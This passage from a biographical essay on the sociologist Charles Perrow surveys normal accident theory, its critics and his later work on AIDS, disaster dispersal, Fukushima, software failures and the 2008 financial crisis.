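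He therefore advised abandoning the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scaling them back, or redesigning them to be more linear and loosely coupled. In the book he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Other systems could become safer by giving up some efficiency. Nuclear plants did not need to store spent fuel in pools above the reactor, for example, and owners could move hazardous plants away from cities. In 1981 he had also proposed requiring each propane truck in a city to carry enough insurance to pay for the buildings it might destroy in an explosion.

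### The forecast of sixteen more accidents

In 1981, Perrow wrote that American nuclear power had had at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents before Three Mile Island. He predicted about sixteen more in the next five years, during which the country's reactors would run for a combined total of about 400 years.

The forecast was much too high when measured against the NRC's later estimates of how close past events came to damaging a reactor core. The NRC calls an event a "significant precursor" if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in 1,000. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes 2005) lists five from July 1981 to June 1986, at the Salem, LaSalle, Hatch, Davis-Besse and Catawba plants. The most dangerous was at Davis-Besse in 1985, with about a 1 in 100 chance of core damage. The list has nine for the five years that began just after Three Mile Island.

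But Perrow did not say what counted as a near accident, and a looser definition gives a very different result. In an earlier study, the NRC counted 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981 alone. The regulator's early estimates were also alarming. According to the NRC's *Board Notification* on its 1982 study, the record for 1969–79 implied 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, about one or two cases would be expected in 400 reactor-years, but American plants had none in the five years Perrow's forecast covered.

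Significant precursors became rarer. Reyes lists at least eleven in the four years before Three Mile Island, while the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* reports that, as of 2013, there had been none since fiscal year 2002. Perrow had said that better training and equipment would reduce ordinary accidents, so the decline does not refute his theory, but it suggests that such improvements could do more than he forecast.

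### High reliability theory

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts began to study organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They developed high reliability theory, the view that training, learning and a strong priority on safety make such a record possible. They also disputed Perrow's claim about control, arguing that an organization could have central direction and still let people on the spot make decisions when something went wrong.

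The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. According to Perrow, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Organizations often failed to learn from near misses, partly because groups within them protected their own interests. Sagan later argued that backup systems could do more harm than good.

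*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that Sagan's evidence could support either side. A near miss may show that the system was lucky or that its defenses worked. It is hard to tell which without knowing how many defenses remained and whether one more failure would have defeated them all.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argued that the Berkeley group's examples were fairly simple and loosely coupled systems, so their safety tended to support Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay landings or divert planes. The paper also objected to Roberts's test for high reliability, which was whether an organization could have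 failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not, because almost any organization still in business would pass it.

High reliability theory may still contain useful advice about running a hazardous system, but its main examples do not show that good management can overcome the combination of complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow.

### Engineers' objections and the problem of testing

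Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her coauthors also criticized Perrow. They agreed that complexity and coupling increase risk, but objected to giving a whole industry one position on the chart, because engineers can choose how complex to make a design and two nuclear plants may differ greatly. Leveson and colleagues added that accident rates do not match the chart. Commercial flying is very safe even though Perrow put aircraft in the most dangerous quarter, while mining and many factories have poor safety records.

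The point about design is good, but the comparison of accident rates is less persuasive. Perrow was predicting where system accidents would happen, and he attributed most accidents in mining and manufacturing to component failures. Leveson and her coauthors also cite chemical plants as dangerous factories that he had placed among the safer systems, but he put chemical plants in the same quadrant as nuclear plants.

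Dulac and colleagues' other main objection was that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one way to improve safety, adding backups. They preferred to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, or to simplify the design. They thought simpler, more loosely coupled designs could usually achieve the same basic goals. This is close to Perrow's own advice to redesign dangerous systems, which he had repeated in his encyclopedia entry ten years earlier. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether companies and governments will accept the loss of efficiency. Perrow doubted they would, which is a judgment more about power and money than about engineering.

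Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, gave two reasons why normal accident theory may be impossible to disprove. However long a system runs safely, a normal accident could still happen later. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundaries. They would still teach the theory because people continue to build technology as if it were false.

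In a footnote to the book, Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly from how often they had system accidents, which he called a "possible circularity". Researchers can avoid this by measuring a system's design before counting its accidents. Perrow cited a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and, by his account, supported the theory. Such research can show that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents than others, but not that an accident at any particular plant is inevitable.

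### Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and Exxon Valdez

Four famous disasters soon followed the book. In 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the book's second edition, said these disasters had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly".

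Perrow disagreed, writing in *Accidents, Normal* that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and all four were clearly avoidable. His best-known idea therefore does not explain these disasters, though they helped to make it famous. He deserves credit for this judgment, since he could easily have claimed them as confirmation.

Bhopal led him to extend the theory. Hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of such a disaster for decades, yet it had happened only once. Perrow concluded that a catastrophe, much like a system accident, needs an unlucky combination of circumstances. There has to be a large release, with the wind blowing toward people who live nearby and have had no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal under other conditions. Perrow thought the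 rarity of such catastrophes might help explain why those in power kept building the plants.

Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, noted that critics had found Perrow's book too narrow because of its technological determinism. It tended to explain accidents by the technology itself, when they are also a social problem. Le Coze found a second message in the book and suggested that it might be the book's most valuable contribution.

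Perrow's explanation of preventable accidents was already largely social. Companies push for more production, which gives small failures more chances to occur. Investigators often blame the operators, so owners can replace or retrain them and leave the system unchanged. People who take risks can also leave others to bear the harm. Perrow described a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting property. It hired more traders, cut its inspectors and encouraged the rest to accept riskier properties. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, but the public suffered more fires and explosions.

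## Later books, public positions and honors

Perrow next studied the AIDS epidemic, a disaster that involved hardly any machinery. From 1986 to 1988 the American Foundation for AIDS Research funded his research on how organizations were responding to it, and in 1990 he and Mauro Guillén published *The AIDS Disaster*. *Review of The AIDS Disaster*, in the American Journal of Sociology, pointed out that people could prevent transmission cheaply with condoms and with bleach for cleaning needles, both sold in most drugstores. Perrow and Guillén wanted to know why the organizations responsible for education and outreach had done so little from 1981 to 1984, when a quick response would have helped most.

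### AIDS and the organizations that failed

In *The AIDS Disaster*, Perrow and Guillén (1990) blamed the federal government for failing to fund education, research and care; state and local governments for acting slowly; and the blood industry for failing to keep its product safe. They also faulted the gay community for not warning and educating its members or changing its behavior fast enough. They drew their evidence largely from New York, the hardest-hit city, where they found patterns of "denial, avoidance, and segregation" (Yale University Press, 1990).

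They gave several explanations. Bureaucracies tend to respond badly to any crisis, and this one needed more money than organizations could or would provide. A "moral majority" lobby also insisted on assigning low priority to a disease that mostly affected gay men and people who injected drugs.

One epidemic, studied mainly in one city, cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Prejudice may have made little difference if organizations are slow in every crisis, but if it was decisive, the same agencies would have moved faster for other patients. Some of the delay was also technical, because blood banks had no test for the virus until 1985, though they could have screened donors more strictly before then.

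### Why prevention and emergency response fall short

In 2003 the National Science Foundation gave Perrow a grant to study how the United States could protect its essential services from disasters. He argued in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) that Americans should keep trying to prevent and respond to disasters but expect to do both badly.

He went through the usual strategies. Prevention gets the most attention, perhaps because companies can make money selling alarms and scanners. Building codes and evacuation plans limit damage, but governments often do not enforce the codes, and many plans are unrealistic. Emergency services can barely handle routine fires and floods. Officials expect the public to panic, although years of research have found that panic is rare. They therefore withhold information and centralize decisions, which hinders the people on the spot who know most about what is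 happening.

Perrow drew his deeper explanation from his earlier work on organizations as tools that people can use for purposes other than the official ones. His main example was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which he considered a model agency in the mid-1990s. Under President George W. Bush, the government put inexperienced political appointees in charge, moved the agency into the new Department of Homeland Security and cut its budget for natural disasters. FEMA then failed badly when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. Its history supports Perrow's point about misuse but also shows that a government can build an effective disaster agency, so failure looks less inevitable than he claimed.

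### Concentration and smaller targets

If organizations will keep failing, Perrow reasoned, it makes sense to reduce the harm that each failure can do. He blamed the growing size of disasters on three kinds of concentration:

- **Energy.** This includes explosive and toxic substances, dry brush, and water behind dams.
- **People.** Many live in risky places such as floodplains and coasts, sometimes next to oil or propane tanks.
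- **Economic and political power.** A few companies dominate industries such as electricity, software and food.

Companies with enough power can win deregulation, which allows them to keep more hazardous material in one place, often near large populations. Perrow gave the airlines as a minor example. Deregulation at first brought more airlines and lower fares. But from the 1990s the industry concentrated again and sent more passengers through a few hub airports, so a computer breakdown at one hub could disrupt a whole region.

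Perrow's remedy was to "shrink the targets" by dispersing people, hazardous materials and corporate power. He wrote that New Orleans could have remained a port with a third of its 450,000 people and would have been much easier to defend and evacuate. A smaller target does less harm whether a storm, a worker or a terrorist sets off the disaster, so planners do not have to guess which one will. He thought the government exaggerated the terrorist threat and said he would recommend the same changes even if that threat disappeared. He did not expect these changes to help much with epidemics or to stop people settling in earthquake zones.

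Ninety-ton tank cars carry chlorine through American cities, and Perrow wrote that a release could endanger up to seven million people. This is a worst-case figure, not an estimate of deaths. He proposed routing the trains around major cities, putting less chlorine in each shipment and storing less at each site. Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, found none of his rail proposals in the government's plan for freight security. The plan instead called for secure storage areas, faster movement and fewer unattended cars, which would be cheaper and less disruptive for the railroads.

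Besides costing more, smaller shipments create more chances for a crash. If a railroad replaces one ninety-ton shipment of chlorine with ten nine-ton shipments, the worst possible release is a tenth as large, but ten times as many shipments could crash. If each is as likely to crash as the original, the average amount of chlorine released stays the same, and the railroad has to pay for the extra trips. Dispersal is still worthwhile if one huge release does far more harm than ten small ones, which is plausible because a huge release can overwhelm hospitals and emergency crews. Perrow also recommended reducing toxicity, and using a less toxic chemical avoids this problem.

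Perrow also thought that breaking up the electric power industry would "barely decrease efficiency". Lewis Branscomb, who reviewed the book in "Risky business" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2007), accepted that the pursuit of economies of scale had made such systems less resilient. But he considered Perrow's politics unrealistic, arguing that if executives have other priorities and governments will not regulate, they will not shrink the targets either. He preferred to build trust between government and industry and look for a balance between efficiency and resilience.

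Perrow knew that industry would resist, and he called for public financing of election campaigns, or at least serious spending limits, to reduce its influence over Congress. That influence proved weaker than he expected. Stockton reported that within months of the book's publication, both houses voted to let states set stricter safety rules for chemical plants, despite the chemical industry's opposition. Stockton suggested that the measure may have passed because supporters had presented the rules as a matter of national security.

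### Nuclear power from Shoreham to Fukushima

Perrow had called for abandoning nuclear power in 1984, and he later helped opponents of particular plants. According to his curriculum vitae, in 1986 he advised and testified for the legislature of Suffolk County, New York, which opposed the Shoreham plant on Long Island. In 1989 he did the same for the Massachusetts attorney general, who was fighting the start of the Seabrook plant in neighboring New Hampshire. Seabrook began commercial operation in 1990, but Shoreham never did. Both plants had many other opponents, so it is hard to judge Perrow's influence from these outcomes.

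In 2006, at 81, Perrow told IEEE Spectrum that he now believed nuclear plants "could be made safer than I had thought" and that he had become more afraid of global warming.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan needed to cool its reactors. Five days later, in a letter that a colleague circulated as *Charles Perrow on the Fukushima Daiichi reactors* (Perrow, 2011), Perrow wrote that the reactors had done "remarkably well" because the three in operation had not melted down. All three had melted down, as the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), confirmed that May.

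His account of the plant's weaknesses has held up better. In *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, Perrow (2011) wrote that the engineers had planned for a wave of at most 10.5 feet and put the plant on a 13-foot cliff. The actual wave was an estimated 30 to 46 feet high. The emergency generators were reportedly in a basement, and the spent-fuel pools were on the fourth floor, where workers could not approach them if radiation rose. A member of parliament had raised the tsunami danger with TEPCO at least twenty times in 2003. A former director of the plant said he had never thought of a tsunami, because there was no precedent for one.

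Perrow blamed this on a habit of considering only what was probable. He preferred what the sociologist Lee Clarke called "possibilistic" thinking, in which planners also ask what the worst possible event would do. This helps planners find cheap precautions, such as protecting generators from floods. It is less helpful for expensive ones, since planners can always imagine something worse and have to stop somewhere.

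He also applied the argument of *The Next Catastrophe* to Fukushima Daiichi, which had six reactors and where TEPCO planned two more. A single flood could cut off power to all of them, and radiation from one could keep workers away from the rest. Perrow thought spreading the reactors over several sites would have greatly reduced the danger at "some small economic penalty", though he did not calculate that penalty. Dispersal along the same coast could also have put more sites in the tsunami's path. The Onagawa plant, farther north, was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely.

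Perrow was less consistent about whether Fukushima was a normal accident, one that nobody could have prevented. In the abstract of *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), an essay published that November in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he presented it as the kind of cascading disaster that normal accidents produce, and concluded that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist". But in the essay itself he called the disaster commonplace and "prosaic". In December 2012, shortly after TEPCO admitted that it had ignored warnings and trained its workers poorly, Perrow wrote that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl had been a normal accident. The later judgment fits his definition better, and his first essay had already listed most of the evidence for it.

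In the same 2012 essay he recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl came two years later, but by his own account it was not a normal accident, so it does not confirm his theory. He again wanted to abandon existing nuclear plants. He also called global warming the "last catastrophe", but he did not weigh the danger of keeping the plants against the danger of burning more fossil fuel in their place.

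Perrow's *Nuclear denial* (2013) argued that governments and the nuclear industry had a strong interest in playing down the health effects of radiation, and followed the dispute from Hiroshima through weapons tests and reactor accidents. Scientists disagree about whether very low doses do any harm, so an official who doubts it is not necessarily hiding something. *Fukushima Forever*, published the same year, warned that the spent-fuel pool at the plant's fourth reactor could collapse. TEPCO finished removing the fuel in December 2014 without such a collapse. Aldrich remembers Perrow speaking to a group of organizational scholars in about 2015 on nuclear power and politicians' refusal to deal with climate change, like a movement leader "recruiting followers to a global cause".

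### The Year 2000 problem and software

Perrow added a postscript to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* about the Y2K problem, the fear that many older computer programs would fail in 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. His publisher, Princeton University Press, reported that he considered it the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. It was an odd example because the fault was known in advance, although nobody could know how thousands of small failures might combine.

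According to MIT Technology Review, Perrow wrote that widespread breakdowns would support his view that societies had linked their computers too tightly. He wrote that a quiet New Year would mean either that the systems were less interdependent than he thought or, more likely, that the preparations had worked. January 1 passed with only a few glitches. Perrow had called the date a kind of test, but the result was weak evidence against his view because he had already offered an explanation for a quiet outcome.

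From 2003 to 2005 Perrow served on a National Research Council committee that studied how to show that software is dependable. *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2008) drew on the committee's report. The US military required certification for its software, but vendors sought only the lowest four of seven levels of assurance for most ordinary commercial products. No study had found that certified programs worked better than others. Perrow thought the federal government, as the biggest customer, could change the market quickly by refusing to buy insecure software.

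Perrow argued that faulty code alone seldom causes a serious failure. More often, the designers did not foresee how people would use the program, or managers ignored a known problem. For example, an American soldier in Afghanistan entered a target's position into a handheld device and then changed its battery. The device reset to the soldier's own position, and the air strike killed him and most of his platoon.

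Perrow's fullest example was a 1991 failure at an AT&T telephone station in New York:

1. During a heat wave, the station tried to switch to its own generators to relieve the city's power company.
2. Someone had set a protective relay wrongly, so the generators did not supply the power the station needed.
3. Batteries took over, but they lasted only six hours, and nobody noticed until they were nearly empty.
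4. Air traffic controllers lost contact with their pilots, and airlines canceled more than 400 flights.

AT&T blamed its technicians for missing the alarms. Their union replied that the three employees responsible had been away at a class on a new alarm system, and that managers had ordered some of the alarms turned off. Perrow observed that without the union, the public might have heard only about operator error.

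When it came to deliberate attacks, Perrow worried most about the design of Microsoft Windows. A modular design limits the connections between a program's parts, so a fault or an intruder in one part has trouble reaching the others. Perrow argued that Microsoft had instead tied its applications closely into the core of the operating system, largely to keep out competitors. Power companies and chemical plants then connected their well-tested control systems to office computers running Windows. In 2003 a worm that attacked Microsoft software disabled a computer system at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for about five hours, while the reactor was shut down.

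Perrow had good evidence that designers can choose modularity. Alan MacCormack and colleagues measured how far a change in one part of a program affected the others, and found that a rewrite of the Mozilla browser had made it more modular than Linux, an operating system written by volunteers in many places. Perrow's evidence against Microsoft was weaker, and he admitted that he could not prove its software was behind the break-ins he described. He also reported a 2008 contest in which hackers broke into an Apple computer in two minutes, while one running Windows lasted a day.

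In 2008 Perrow wrote that a software failure might kill 1,000 or more people in perhaps five or ten years. The published version, *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2011), repeated the forecast. No software failure is known to have killed that many by 2021. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software played a central part, killed 346. The published version also offered a new explanation for why one company's dominance had not done more harm. It argued that users run so many combinations of networks, firewalls and security programs that few attacks can reach them all. This is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that virtually all of the country's critical infrastructure was at risk.

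### Why the financial crisis "was not an accident"

Some scholars applied Perrow's theory to the 2008 financial crisis, which seemed to fit it well. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) described a highly complex and tightly coupled financial sector in which an unusual number of mortgage defaults set off a much larger collapse.

Perrow (2010) rejected this in the same volume. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, he argued that the people in charge had known they were exposing their firms, their clients and the public to great risks. In a normal accident, nobody understands what is about to happen, but he later wrote that the firms' own risk assessors, government agencies and investors such as Warren Buffett had warned of this crisis for years, and that Goldman Sachs bet against loans it was selling to clients. Complexity made deception easier and tight coupling spread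 the damage, but he did not think they had caused the crisis.

He also rejected the idea that financial leaders were victims of an ideology, people who had sincerely believed that markets would regulate themselves. He thought they had shaped that ideology for their own benefit and used it to win a decade of deregulation.

Perrow called his evidence anecdotal. Evidence that someone issued a warning does not show that a particular executive believed it, and some may have convinced themselves that the danger was small. His case is strongest for the firms that sold loans while betting against them. His explanation was also partly structural. He regretted that in 1999 the government had allowed the same firm to combine ordinary banking with riskier investment business, because the separation had given the system some modularity. He still thought finance could learn from the study of accidents,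 and Harford (2011), in *What we can learn from a nuclear reactor*, reported that Perrow was convinced bankers and their regulators should have been paying attention to safety engineering.

### Honors, death and later uses

Management scholars honored Perrow at least as often as sociologists did. The Academy of Management gave *Normal Accidents* its George R. Terry Book Award in 1985. It gave Perrow its Richard D. Irwin Award for scholarly contributions in 1994 and held a special session on his work in 1995. *The AIDS Disaster* won a human rights book award from the Gustavus Myers Center in 1991. Perrow was a vice president of the Eastern Sociological Society. In 2003, the year the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart, he ran workshops for NASA's shuttle and space station managers.

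The American Sociological Association gave him its Distinguished Career Award in 2019, according to the New Haven Independent. He died at home on November 12 of that year, aged 94.

Researchers have since applied his theory to technology that barely existed when he devised it, such as computer programs that buy and sell automatically in financial markets. Min and Borch (2021), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drew on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a firm that uses such programs. They concluded that these markets are complex and tightly coupled enough to produce large accidents, including "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes. They also recommended practices from the rival high reliability theory. Perrow's list of publications, which runs to October 2010, includes no title on artificial intelligence.
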